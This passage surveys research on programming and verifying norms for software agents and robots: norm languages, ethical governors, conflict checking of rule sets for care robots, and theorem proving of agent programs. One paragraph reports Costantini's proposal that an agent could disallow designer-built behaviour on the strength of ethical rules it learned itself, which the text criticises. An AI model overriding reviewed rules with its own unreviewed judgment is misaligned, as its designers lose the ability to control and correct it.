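The NPL interpreter derives new facts from existing ones, such as "this obligation is unfulfilled" or "Alice owes a fine", but it doesn't collect the fine. Yan and colleagues put an interpreter inside each agent, where such a fact becomes a belief that can trigger a plan. They also added separate rules for sanctions to the language and applied it to the control software of a yoghurt-filling plant. If a valve puts the wrong amount in a bottle and has a poor record, the agent in charge of the filling station orders it to correct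 its flow estimate. After three consecutive violations, the agent orders the valve to clean itself. After five, the plant can stop sending orders to that station or call for a manual repair. These sanctions are meant to fix the machine, which makes more sense for software than a fine does. Yan and colleagues left testing in the real plant, to see whether the sanctions improve filling, for future work.

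### Institutions as answer set programs

*InstAL* (Padget, Elakehal and colleagues, 2016) describes a language of the same name for norms about events. The language separates external events, such as sending a document, from institutional events, such as the opening of a call for tenders. A generation rule specifies when an external event counts as an institutional one, and a consequence rule specifies which facts the institutional event adds or removes.

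In the tendering example, bidders gain *permission* and *power* to register a bid only when the request for tenders is published. In InstAL, an event without permission causes a violation, while an event without power has no effect on the institution, so an early bid is both a violation and void. Declaring an action void is an alternative to gates and fines, but it only works for actions whose effects depend on the institution. For example, a station can declare a forged ticket void, but declaring a push void wouldn't stop someone from falling onto the tracks.

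Once a bidder has registered, InstAL creates an obligation consisting of an action (submit the bid), a deadline (the close of submissions) and a violation event (late submission). The deadline is an event, so it does not need a clock.

A compiler turns these rules into an answer set program, and each solution that the solver finds is a possible history of events and states. A designer can ask for all the histories in which a late bid wins the contract, for example. According to the InstAL project pages, the user sets the number of time steps, so a search that finds nothing rules out the problem only up to that length. In the worst case, the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of events. Monitoring a running system needs much less computation, because the solver takes one event and computes only the next state. Agents can then receive their new obligations or ask whether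 a planned action would comply. Padget and colleagues leave the response to a violation up to the participants.

### SLEEC rules and their "unless" clauses

SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, usually apply to a single agent such as a care robot. Ethicists, lawyers and users help to write them, so the language stays close to English. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give this rule for a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home:

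```
when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes
unless userOccupied then RemindLater
```

Each name refers to something the robot or its software can detect or do. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives such rules a precise logical form. Logic programming systems can process this form, and so can SAT solvers, which search for ways to make a formula true.

"Unless" is hard to interpret when a norm has several exceptions in a row. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) criticises earlier work for treating it as an inclusive "or". On that reading, "A unless B unless C" could mean either "A or B or C" or "(A or B) and (A or C)". If only B is true, the first formula is true and the second is false. The paper replaces "unless" with an explicit if-then-else.

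De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, keep the word and fix its meaning by order. They wrote nine rules for a robot that supports diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. Under one of them, the robot shows a resting patient the next exercise after a minute. There are three exceptions, in this order:

- If the patient has done too few repetitions, the robot encourages her.
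- If it has already encouraged her, it asks on its screen how she would like to go on.
- If the exercises have caused her physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

De Sanctis and colleagues state that the last exception whose condition holds takes priority, but they also write that the robot checks for physical problems only after it has given encouragement. If a patient stops early because her knee hurts, the robot would alert a nurse at once according to the first statement, but would urge her to continue before doing so according to the second. They add that severe problems belong in the robot's main program and not in these rules, which makes the conflict less serious but doesn't resolve it.

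SLEEC also has an "otherwise" clause, which *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) describes as a fallback. It makes it possible to write a small station norm in both NPL and SLEEC: anyone on the platform without a ticket has five minutes to buy one, or else pays a fine. In NPL, with the extension by Yan and colleagues, it could look like this:

```
norm n1 : at_platform(P) & not ticket(P)
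    -> obligation(P, at_platform(P), ticket(P), `5 minutes`)
    if unfulfilled: late(P).
sanction-rule late(P) -> sanction(P, fine(10)).
```

In SLEEC, it takes two lines:

```
when EnterWithoutTicket then BuyTicket within 5 minutes
otherwise PayFine
```

The two versions treat a common kind of fare dodger differently. A passenger who boards a train after four minutes is no longer on the platform, so her NPL obligation becomes inactive and she owes nothing, whereas the SLEEC rule, once triggered, still requires her to buy a ticket or pay the fine. Writing `true` as the "while" condition in the NPL version would keep her obligation active after she boards. NPL also treats the fine as a fact for some other agent or the environment to act on, while SLEEC makes paying it the passenger's own next duty and provides for nothing further if she ignores it.

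### Agents that weigh norms, and governors that overrule them

Agents can also reason about norms, though none of these interpreters requires it. *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presents N-2APL, a language for agents that do this. An organisation sends the agent obligations and prohibitions, each with a sanction. The agent treats an obligation as another goal, which is as important as avoiding the sanction.

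Their example is an agent that reviews papers for conferences. Suppose it is noon, the agent has two reviews due at five that take two hours each, and a family emergency needs its attention until two. The interpreter goes through the plans from most to least important and schedules each one only if all the plans in the schedule can still meet their deadlines. It schedules the emergency first, then the review for the major conference, which the agent can finish by four. That leaves only an hour for the review for a small workshop, so the agent drops it and accepts the sanction. The interpreter also drops any plan that would violate a prohibition more important than the plan's goal. With a different order of importance, the same program can produce a "social" agent, which puts every obligation before its own goals, or a "selfish" one, which does the reverse.

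This scheduling is fast, with a running time that grows with the square of the number of plans, but Alechina and colleagues prove that the speed depends on restrictions. One is that an important goal must outweigh any number of less important ones, so the agent would miss twenty workshop reviews rather than be late with one for the major conference. Finding the set of plans with the greatest total value instead is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. Giving prohibitions real-time deadlines also makes the problem intractable.

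Such an agent weighs the sanction for violating a norm against its other aims. The threat of a blacklist deters a human reviewer who cares about her reputation, but it deters a program only if the programmer has ranked avoiding it above the agent's other aims. Whoever issues the norm therefore chooses the sanction but doesn't control how much weight the agent gives it. Yan and colleagues report that most other norm-aware designs avoid this problem by never letting the agent violate a norm, for example by filtering out forbidden actions before it chooses. One exception, Nu-BDI, picks the plan that violates the norms least.

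An ethical governor is a separate component that vets each action an agent proposes and can block or replace it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed one for armed military robots in the late 2000s, and policies for language-model agents now work similarly. De Sanctis and colleagues built a comparable component for their rehabilitation robot. It wraps around the robot's software, monitors what happens, evaluates the SLEEC rules in a formal model that runs alongside the robot, and adjusts the robot's behaviour accordingly. Developers can add or remove rules without rewriting the robot's main program. De Sanctis and colleagues found that the component caused negligible delay in simulation and on a real robot.

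A governor that can only veto actions can enforce prohibitions but not obligations. If a patient needs a nurse and the robot stands still in the corridor, there is no action to veto. The rehabilitation robot's component must therefore also be able to start actions, which makes it a second decision-maker whose own mistakes matter.

In *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, Costantini (2020) proposes putting the checks inside the agent, because certification before deployment can't fully cover an agent that keeps learning. The agent checks selected conditions when needed or at a frequency the designer sets, and carries out a repair if one fails. Costantini compares this to the "restraining bolt" that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, but would also let the agent disallow behaviour its designers built in if that behaviour violated ethical rules it had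 since learned. This might correct a designer's oversight, but it would also let the agent override reviewed rules with learned ones that nobody has reviewed.

### Three hard cases

Some duties arise only because an agent has broken another duty. Nobody may be on the platform without a ticket, but anyone who is there without one must pay a fine. Simple logics of obligation cannot easily express such duties, because they define a duty as something that happens in every ideal world, and in an ideal world there are no fare dodgers to pay fines. The norm languages avoid this problem by treating a violation as an ordinary fact that can trigger another rule. In an example by Yan and colleagues, Alice misses a three-second deadline and incurs a fine. Bob must then collect the fine within two seconds, and if he fails, a further rule requires his removal from the system. No rule covers a failure to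 remove Bob, and Yan and colleagues assume that the environment takes care of it. Any such chain has to end with something the system does automatically.

The reviewing agent handles this case badly. Once it can no longer meet a deadline, it abandons the review because the sanction is certain. The conference would probably still want the review a day late, but to get it from this agent, the conference would have to issue a new obligation with its own deadline and sanction.

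Sometimes an agent can't satisfy two norms at once. The home-care robot that Calinescu and colleagues describe must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If it finds the user on the floor and the user assents, it must also call within four minutes. Without the user's assent, it must not call during those four minutes. Suppose the user falls at noon and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off at 12:01. The robot has to call by 12:03 but may not call before 12:04. Each rule is sensible alone, and it took a software tool to detect the conflict. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which always leaves time for the call about the fire. An explicit exception for fire would let the robot call immediately.

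The languages handle such clashes differently. In N-2APL, the agent follows the more important norm. SLEEC orders the exceptions within a rule but not the rules themselves. In the language of Dastani and colleagues, an action can't take place if it would make the counts-as rules contradict each other, so a mistake in the norms can block an action. This may only be annoying at a station, but a care robot that froze because of a contradiction could leave someone lying on the floor.

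The hardest norms to program contain terms that the agent can't observe. "Keep a safe distance" has to become a number of metres, and a distance that is safe on a dry floor may not be safe on a wet one. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* cites a rule under which a healthcare robot opens the curtains if the user is "highly distressed". To program this rule, someone has to decide which signs of distress the robot can measure and how strong they must be. Calinescu and colleagues use *proxies*, observable stand-ins for a value. Their proxy for respecting the user's autonomy is assent, which the robot detects through voice recognition.

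The rule about falls depends heavily on its proxy. It bans the emergency call if `humanAssents` is false. A user who says "no, leave me alone" makes it false, but so might an unconscious user's silence. Unless the software distinguishes silence from refusal, the robot must wait four minutes when a call is most urgent. This could happen even if the rule's logic is correct and the interpreter follows it exactly.

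### Preventing violations or punishing them

Supporters of enforcement argue mainly that it leaves agents more autonomy than regimentation does. Dastani and colleagues write that regimentation drastically reduces autonomy, and they criticize ISLANDER and AMELI, an earlier pair of tools for electronic institutions, for making all violations impossible. Yan and colleagues agree, and add that institutions usually rely on a central authority for regimentation, which becomes impractical in large, distributed systems. They would rather have agents supervise each other.

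The value of an agent's autonomy depends on who owns the agent. In an online market, traders bring their own software, which the operator can't inspect or change, and they have a legitimate interest in making their own choices. A hospital gains nothing from its robot's autonomy in itself, but it may still want some flexibility because the people who write the norms can't foresee everything. For example, a ticket gate that follows its norm by staying shut during a fire traps people on the platform.

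A railway can tolerate some fare dodging because fines make up for the lost fares, but no sanction on a robot makes up for a patient's broken hip. Sanctions also come too late for the first victim, and they influence future behaviour only if the agent's program takes them into account. These are strong reasons to block actions that could cause serious and irreversible harm, if the system can recognise them in advance. For lesser offences, or where a blocked action might turn out to be necessary, it is better to leave the violation possible and respond to it.

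Designers who block an action still need a norm for when it happens anyway. A gate can break, and a sensor can misread a receipt as a ticket. If the designers assume that every passenger has a ticket, the program will have no rule for someone who is already on the train without one.

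## Checking a set of norms for conflicts and gaps

If a train station's norms have no rule for a passenger who is already on the train without a ticket, someone could find that gap before anyone writes an agent. Norms can also conflict. Lawyers, ethicists, engineers and future users may all contribute rules for one care robot, and none of them can easily see how the rules combine. If two rules contradict each other, no programmer can build a robot that obeys both. Someone testing the finished robot would notice the contradiction only by producing the right events in the right order.

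### Five faults in a rule set

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines the faults in terms of the behaviours that a set of SLEEC rules permits. A behaviour is a finite series of events with their times, plus the value of each measure, such as whether the user is undressed. The rules permit a behaviour if it breaks none of them.

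It would be no use to ask simply whether the rules permit any behaviour at all. Every rule begins with "when", so nobody breaks a rule on a day when nothing happens, and even hopelessly contradictory rules permit that day. The definitions therefore ask what happens once a rule applies. These examples adapt theirs, which mostly concern a robot that helps people dress:

- A rule has a *vacuous conflict* if no permitted behaviour ever triggers it. Suppose the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes when a dressed user asks, but must not open them within 40 minutes of any request. Whenever a dressed user asks, the robot has to break a rule.
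- A rule has a *situational conflict* if some history that has broken no rule so far triggers it and leaves no way to continue without breaking one. Suppose the robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling for support, and must keep them closed for 30 minutes after it starts dressing the user. If it calls at noon and starts dressing her at 12:10 with the curtains still closed, it can't obey both rules. If it starts at 12:05, it has five minutes to spare.
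- A rule is *redundant* if removing it permits no additional behaviour. A rule to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request adds nothing to a rule to open them within 20.
- A rule set is *over-restrictive* for a stated purpose if no permitted behaviour achieves it. Suppose the robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. It can't then stay with her for half an hour, which may be what she needs.
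- A rule set is *insufficient* for a stated harm if some permitted behaviour includes it. Suppose the robot must open the curtains on request "unless the user is undressed", and must finish dressing her within two minutes of starting. It can obey both rules and still expose her to the street, because this "unless" only removes the duty to open the curtains and doesn't forbid opening them.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* recommends repairing vacuous conflicts before situational ones, because any situation that triggers a vacuously conflicting rule also creates a situational conflict. It leaves redundancies until last because they are the least serious fault and repairing a conflict can change them.

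### Checking two rules at a time

*Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that translates each SLEEC rule into tock-CSP. This process algebra describes a process by the events it can take part in, and uses the event `tock` to mark the passing of one unit of time. For each pair of rules that share an event or measure, the tool defines a process that does only what both rules allow. A model checker then explores all the states of that process to look for a deadlock, a state in which nothing more can happen. It finds one for two rules about opening the curtains. RuleA requires the robot to open them within three seconds of any request, and RuleB forbids it to open them if the user is undressed.

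The tool reports a request from an undressed user followed by three `tock`s. At that point RuleB forbids the robot to open the curtains, and RuleA doesn't allow another second to pass until the robot opens them.

The tool found four conflicting pairs and two redundant pairs among nine rules for a dressing robot, and one conflict and seven redundancies among seven rules for a firefighting drone. On a laptop, the checks took under 30 seconds for the robot and under 70 seconds for the drone. Getir Yaman and colleagues expect a set of 100 to 200 rules to take no more than tens of minutes, which looks optimistic. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of rules, so if seven rules take 70 seconds, 100 would take about four hours. The actual time may be shorter, because the tool skips pairs with nothing in common and a larger set may contain many of those.

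Whether the drone's two rules conflict depends on how the exception is translated. One rule requires an alarm when the battery is critical and the drone detects a person. The other requires an alarm when the battery is critical, unless the drone detects a person, in which case it goes home. Getir Yaman and colleagues read the exception as a ban on the alarm. Under the definitions of Feng and colleagues, the drone could obey both rules by sounding the alarm and flying home.

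The lawyers, ethicists and other stakeholders who helped design SLEEC nevertheless strongly preferred "unless" to alternatives such as if-then-else, according to *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). These stakeholders found rules with several exceptions easier to read that way. People and tools can therefore disagree about what the same written rule requires.

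### Checking the whole set at once

Some faults involve more than two rules. Suppose one rule requires the robot to give a signal on request, and another requires it to open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. Together they make a 30-minute rule for opening the curtains redundant, although neither does so alone.

Feng and colleagues therefore translate the whole set into first-order logic, which can make statements about all events of a kind. The 30-minute rule becomes roughly "for every request at time *t* from a dressed user, there is an opening of the curtains between *t* and *t* + 30". Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, then adds one more statement and asks a solver whether any behaviour satisfies everything:

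| Fault | Rules in the query | Added statement | The fault exists if there is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | All | The rule applies at some point | No solution |
| Redundancy | All except the suspect rule | Something breaks the suspect rule | No solution |
| Over-restriction | All | The desired behaviour happens | No solution |
| Insufficiency | All | The harm happens | A solution |

If there is no solution, the solver proves this, and the tool highlights the phrases in the rules that the proof depends on. In a check for insufficiency, a solution is a short timed account of how the harm can happen.

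Situational conflicts don't fit this table, because the tool has to show that *every* continuation of some history breaks a rule. It looks instead for a history in which a rule requires a response that other duties already block. Every conflict it finds is real, but it can miss conflicts that arise without such a block, so finding none doesn't prove that there are none.

Feng and colleagues tried the tool on nine projects, including a forest-protection agent, a hospital triage system and a self-driving car that gives way to emergency vehicles. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules, between 15 and 39 per project. They reviewed and agreed on the rules by hand before the tool checked them. It took less than a minute per project on a laptop and found:

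- no vacuous conflicts
- 20 situational conflicts
- 8 redundancies
- 2 cases of over-restriction, both in a system that monitors whether a driver is attentive
- 38 cases of insufficiency, with at least one in every project

These figures add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62. Each conflict involved two or three rules and depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 measures, so it's easy to see how a careful manual review missed them. Over half of the faults were gaps, and 60% of the repairs added a rule. The car project started with 19 rules and gained 20 more. Any added rule could conflict with an older one, so a repaired set needs another check.

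The stakeholders estimated that using the tool instead of the manual review would have saved them at least ten hours. They co-wrote the paper, though they had no part in developing the tool, and the study had no control group. The study is good evidence that the tool finds real faults quickly, but it doesn't show how many remain.

### Repairing the rule about falls

In the conflict described earlier, the home-care robot's deadline for reporting a fire expires before its ban on calling help for a fallen user who doesn't assent. With one `tock` per minute, the counterexample would read:

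```
HumanOnFloor, humanAssents.false, tock, SmokeDetectorAlarm, tock, tock
```

After the last `tock`, the robot's two minutes to report the fire are over, but the four-minute ban lasts one more minute.

Calinescu and colleagues report that LEGOS-SLEEC also flags the rule about falls as over-restrictive, because it delays help even for an unconscious user, who can't assent. Their revised rule is meant to remove both faults by shortening the ban from four minutes to one and applying it only if the user is responsive and doesn't assent.

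The rule checks responsiveness through a new measure, `userResponsive`. The robot must now be able to ask "Are you okay?" and use machine learning to recognise whether the user responds. The repair therefore makes the rule depend on more learned perception, which the rule checker doesn't examine.

The shorter ban leaves time to report the fire if the alarm follows the fall, but not always if the alarm comes first. Suppose the alarm sounds at noon, so the robot must call by 12:02. At 12:01:30, before the robot has called, the user falls and refuses help, and the ban lasts until 12:02:30. This is still a situational conflict by Feng and colleagues' definition. A robot that calls as soon as the alarm sounds avoids it, but the rules allow the robot to wait.

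Calinescu and colleagues also describe a runtime component that gives the smoke alarm priority over the ban, which would resolve the conflict in either order. But this priority isn't in the revised rules, so checking the rules doesn't check the priority. It would be better to write an exception for fire into the rule about falls.

### Checking norms together with agents

A flawless rule set doesn't ensure that an agent will obey it. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues chose tock-CSP partly because it also lets them compare a model of the agent with the rules. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, the designers mistakenly let the home-care robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The tool finds a run in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the task and two more to call, a minute longer than the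 original rule allows.

When several agents share an environment, designers also need to know whether the norms affect the group as intended. Aştefănoaei and colleagues use model checking to see whether a system enforces or regiments its norms. Dennis, Tinnemeier and Meyer, in *Model Checking Normative Agent Organisations*, go further by checking the norms together with the agents' own programs.

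The example is a classic puzzle about shared resources. Agents sit around a table with one stick between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs two sticks to eat. If everyone picks up the stick on their right and waits for the other, nobody ever eats. A norm prevents this by requiring odd-numbered agents to start with the right stick and even-numbered agents with the left. An agent that violates the norm loses its food. An agent that has no food and holds no sticks gets food as a reward, to encourage agents to put their sticks down after eating.

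Dennis and colleagues checked three properties with three groups of three agents each:

| Property | Agents that follow the norm | Agents that all start with the right stick | Agents that act almost at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all hold their right stick, or all their left, at least one has eaten | True (40 minutes) | False (2 minutes) | False (16 seconds) |
| No punished agent has food | True (40 minutes) | True (30 minutes) | False (11 seconds) |
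| After a violation, an agent has no more food or later earns a reward | True (67 minutes) | True (62 minutes) | True (15 hours) |

The first row shows that the norm works only if the agents follow it. In the second group, the organisation correctly detects and punishes the violation, but the agents still get stuck because their programs don't respond to the punishment. The second row reveals a loophole that lets a punished agent put down its sticks without having eaten and collect the reward, which gives it food again. The agents in the first two groups never do this because they hold on to their sticks until they have eaten.

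The checks also exposed a mistake in the organisation's own program. When an agent reached for a stick that a neighbour was holding, the program at first sent no reply. In some runs, the agent then assumed that it had the stick and reached for the other one, violating the norm even though it was trying to comply. Dennis and colleagues found the mistake because they had included agents whose programs the model checker could inspect. It would have been hard to spot with random agents, because the property that revealed it fails for them anyway.

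This kind of check is slow. Dennis and colleagues cut the number of agents from five to three to save time, and the random agents could take at most five actions each. They also had to rework the norm language's semantics for their tool, and didn't verify that the new version matches the original. The results therefore cover one small organisation under the reworked semantics.

### Consistent rules can still be wrong

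The main objection to checking norms in this way is that a consistent set of rules can still be bad. For example, the rule "When the user falls, play music within one minute" conflicts with no other rule. A check for insufficiency would expose the problem only if someone had listed as a harm that a fallen user is left without help.

The solver doesn't distinguish harms from purposes either. In one example, Feng and colleagues treat a dressed user's request to open the curtains as a privacy concern, and in another they treat the same statement as desirable behaviour. The solver finds a permitted behaviour both times, which counts as a fault in the first example and a good result in the second only because people labelled the statement differently.

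Some conflicts are also disagreements about values. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a system to stop monitoring her vital signs while it rates her health risk as high. She also asks for privacy and doesn't consent to the system alerting anyone. A tool can detect this conflict, but people have to decide whether her refusal should count. Calinescu and colleagues accept that the stakeholders may never agree, in which case they would cancel the robot and regard that as a positive outcome.

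Supporters of these tools can reply that a diagnosis gives people something definite to correct. It is much easier to say whether a robot may open the curtains at 12:20 while a patient is undressed than whether 30 rules respect her dignity. In the nine projects, the stakeholders discussed 44 reported gaps, including whether patients should be able to disconnect the sensors that track their health, and dismissed six as spurious. This is a good reply for harms that someone has thought to list, but it doesn't help with harms that nobody has thought of. Two of the nine rule sets came from just one technical and one non-technical stakeholder.

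Stakeholders also need to understand the diagnosis. Getir Yaman and colleagues asked eight people, including lawyers and philosophers, to write rules for their own projects. The participants found the language easy but wanted clearer messages than the model checker's raw output. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to explain such output to people without technical training.

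A language model's explanation may be wrong, and so may any repair it suggests. Running the checker again shows whether a repair has removed the conflict, but deleting the smoke-alarm rule would also remove it. Someone who knows each rule's purpose still has to decide whether the new version serves that purpose.

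## Theorem proving applied to agent programs

Dennis and colleagues needed up to 15 hours to check a property of three agents around a table, and the result does not cover a fourth agent. A proof avoids this limit because it does not go through the states one by one. It shows, from the semantics of the language and a description of each action, that every possible run has some property, so one proof can cover infinitely many runs. But people have to find the proof, which usually takes a lot of work, and it holds only for an agent and a world that fit the descriptions.

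### From single actions to whole runs

Much of this work concerns GOAL, a language in which an agent chooses each action from its current beliefs and goals. In de Boer and colleagues' semantics for GOAL, a run is an infinite sequence of mental states linked by actions. If an action is scheduled when its condition is false, the mental state stays the same.

Logicians describe a single action with a Hoare triple, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare. It consists of a condition before the action, the action itself and a condition after it. Jensen, in *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (2022), gives this one for an agent that has to fetch a block from a room and deliver it to a drop zone:

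```
{ B in-dropzone ∧ ¬ B holding }   go-room   { B in-room }
```

If the agent believes that it is in the drop zone, and does not believe that it is holding a block, then after `go-room` it believes that it is in the room. The person writing the proof supplies this triple as an axiom, and the logic does not prove that the agent would really arrive. Other axioms specify what an action does not change, for example that going to the room does not put a block in the agent's hands. Some triples follow from the semantics of GOAL and hold for every program. For example, unless the agent drops a goal, after any action it either still has that goal or believes that it has achieved it.

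A safety property states that something never happens. It can be proved by showing that the agent starts in a permitted state and that no action can take it out of the permitted states. For an agent with five actions, proving five triples, one for each action, can therefore be enough to show that an agent that starts in a permitted state never believes it is in two places at once, however long it runs.

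A liveness property states that something eventually happens, which takes more work. Consider the agent's trip from the drop zone to the room. Let P be the situation in which the agent believes it is in the drop zone, does not believe it is next to a block or holding one, and has the goal of collecting one. Let Q be the same situation, except that the agent believes it is in the room. Jensen's rule derives "P eventually leads to Q" from two facts:

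- Whichever action's turn comes in P, the result is either P again or Q.
- For at least one action, the result is always Q.

Here `go-room` leads to Q. The other four actions change nothing in P because their conditions are false. The agent can't pick up a block unless it is next to one, and it can't put one down or return to the drop zone unless it is holding one. It can approach a block only when it is in the room. This last point relies on the agent never believing it is in two places at once, so the liveness proof uses the safety property. The agent can therefore leave P only for Q.

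The agent could still stay in P forever if `go-room` were never scheduled. De Boer and colleagues exclude this by assuming fairness, which means that every action is always scheduled again later. Jensen then chains five such steps (reaching the room, reaching the block, picking it up, returning and putting it down) to prove that the agent, from its initial state, will eventually believe that it has collected the block.

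### Proofs on paper and proofs in Isabelle

De Boer and colleagues used their logic to prove their shopping agent correct by hand, even though the printed program mixes up `current_website` and `current_webpage`. A proof assistant would treat the two names as unrelated and reject the first step of the proof.

In *On using Theorem Proving for Cognitive Agent-oriented Programming*, Jensen, Hindriks and Villadsen recommend proof assistants partly because a small, trusted core program checks every proof. They concede that the tools are still used mostly by specialists, and on fairly limited cases, because larger programs take too much effort. They hope that agent programs will be easier to verify, since languages such as GOAL express complicated decisions in few lines.

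The work on GOAL uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. In *Towards Verifying GOAL Agents in Isabelle/HOL*, Jensen started with propositional logic and the definition of a mental state, and proved that the rules for deriving theorems of propositional logic are sound, meaning that they yield only true statements. Jensen skipped the proof that the rules are complete, meaning that they yield every true statement. That proof is much harder and matters less here, because a sound but incomplete system may fail to prove some true statements but never proves a false one.

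By 2022 the formalisation had grown from about 400 lines to about 2,400 and covered actions, Hoare triples and the step from those triples to proofs that something never or eventually happens. The block-fetching agent took another 1,100 lines, although it has only five actions and only one of them makes sense in any given state. The proof can therefore be long even when the program is short. Jensen calls writing such proofs by hand tedious and says that Isabelle's automation isn't yet suited to them.

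Contradictory axioms about the actions would allow a proof of anything, including that a broken agent succeeds. Jensen's framework therefore requires a proof that the axioms are consistent, which means showing that some way of updating the agent's beliefs satisfies all of them at once.

Isabelle did not check the translation from GOAL code into logic. In *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent*, Jensen translated by hand the code of a similar agent in a simulated building, and then proved on paper that the agent collects a red block. The translation was difficult because the code doesn't state what the actions do. The entry for `goTo` gives its effect as "true", because a GOAL agent is supposed to learn from its senses where it has ended up. Jensen had to infer the effect from the rules that turn perceptions into beliefs, and the programmer had to label each of these rules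 with the action it belongs to.

The translation also relies on the strong assumptions that only the agent changes anything, that each action has one possible outcome and takes no time, and that the agent knows the initial state completely. In the simulator, an agent normally discovers a block only when it enters the block's room, so Jensen wrote the block's position into the agent's initial beliefs. Jensen says the need for complete knowledge severely limits the method's usefulness. The agent in Isabelle simplifies such code further. If someone makes a mistake in translating or simplifying the code, Isabelle may accept a valid proof about a different program.

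The fairness assumption can also cause a mismatch. By default, a GOAL agent takes the first rule that applies. This makes no difference to Jensen's agent, whose rules never apply at the same time. In another program, however, an early rule might always apply, so a later one would never be used, contrary to the fairness assumption in the proof.

Natasha Alechina, Mehdi Dastani and colleagues dealt with this kind of problem for SimpleAPL, a simplified version of 3APL. Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, describes how they translate a program and its starting state into propositional dynamic logic and pass the result to an existing theorem prover. [A]φ means that φ holds after every way of carrying out A, and ⟨A⟩φ means that it holds after at least one. The translation includes the interpreter's strategy, such as whether it alternates between plans or finishes one before starting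 another, so the prover can prove properties that are true under one strategy and false under another. According to Winikoff, they seemed to have applied the method only to toy programs with a single agent and a couple of plans.

Jensen reports finding no earlier work that used a proof assistant to verify agents. But Winikoff describes how Shapiro and colleagues translated ConGolog programs for the proof assistant PVS and verified properties of a simple meeting scheduler.

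Some recent work uses the word "verification" for a much weaker check. Mendez and Brännström (2026), in *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems*, present software that checks every step in a finite record of states and actions against a set of rules. In one example, a rule forbids people who know the truth from sharing a lie, so a record fails if an informed person shares one. They then add emotional states and limit the rule to people who feel no conflict between their beliefs and actions. A record in which an informed person shares the lie now passes if that person feels such a conflict.

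They prove that the check always finishes and that the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of rules and the length of the record. These proofs about the checker are useful, but they don't show that an agent program will produce only records that pass. Part of Soda, the language they use, can be translated into input for the proof assistant Lean, which might make a proof of that easier to attempt.

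### A robot that clears up rubbish

Winikoff's example of a waste-disposal robot is small enough to give the program and the proof in full. The robot works on a square grid. Each location contains some number of units of rubbish, possibly none, and some locations have bins, whose positions the robot knows. For each location, the robot stores either an estimate of the rubbish there or the value "unknown". It has finished when it holds nothing and its estimate for every location is zero. It has seven plans for the event "achieve goal clean":

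| Plan | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | The amount of rubbish here is unknown | Sense it |
| 1b | The robot holds nothing and its estimates are all zero | Stop |
| 1c | It holds nothing, its estimate here is zero, and it knows of rubbish elsewhere | Move to a location with rubbish |
| 1c′ | It holds nothing, its estimate here is zero, and it knows of no rubbish but has unexplored locations | Move to an unexplored location |
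| 2 | It holds nothing and its estimate here is above zero | Pick up as much as it can carry |
| 3 | It holds rubbish and is not at a bin | Move to a bin |
| 4 | It holds rubbish and is at a bin | Drop the rubbish |

After every action except stopping, the robot posts the same goal again and chooses a plan for its new situation.

To prove that the robot finishes, Winikoff defines a number M that measures how much work remains:

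```
M = h/2 + the sum of w(ℓ) over all locations ℓ
```

Here h is the amount of rubbish the robot holds, and w(ℓ) is its estimate for location ℓ. If the amount there is unknown, w(ℓ) is N + 1, where N is any number chosen so that no location has more than N units of rubbish. M is zero exactly when the robot has reached its goal. The actions affect M as follows:

- Sensing replaces N + 1 with N or less, so M falls by at least 1.
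- Picking up *t* units lowers an estimate by *t* and raises h by *t*, so M falls by *t*/2.
- Dropping the load reduces h to zero, so M falls by half the load.
- Moving doesn't change M, but the robot never moves twice in a row. After plan 1c it picks up rubbish, and after plan 1c′ it senses. After plan 3 it drops its load, though it may sense first.

The rubbish in the robot's hands has to count as half so that M falls both when the robot picks it up and when the robot drops it.

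Suppose there are only two locations, a clean one with a bin, where the robot starts, and a corner with two units of rubbish. The robot can carry one unit, N is 3 and both amounts are unknown, so M starts at 8. Sensing at the bin lowers it to 4. The robot moves to the corner and senses again, which lowers M to 2. It then picks up a unit (M = 1.5), drops it in the bin (1), goes back for the other (0.5) and drops that too (0).

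In general, M falls by at least a half with every two actions and can't fall below zero. Winikoff concludes that it must reach zero, at which point the robot has achieved its goal.

### How the robot failed

Winikoff also implemented the robot and started it in situations that the proof had not considered. In some of them its estimates were wrong, and in others there were no bins. The robot failed in several ways:

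- It stopped with rubbish left on the grid. If its estimate for a dirty location was zero, it had no reason to go there.
- It got into an endless loop. If it expected rubbish where there was none, plan 2 picked up nothing and changed nothing, so plan 2 applied again. (Winikoff's software detected this and aborted the run.)
- It aborted because it had no way to continue. If it expected one unit, found three and could carry them all, its estimate became −2. This is neither zero, nor above zero, nor "unknown", so after dealing with everything else the robot could neither stop nor find anywhere to go.
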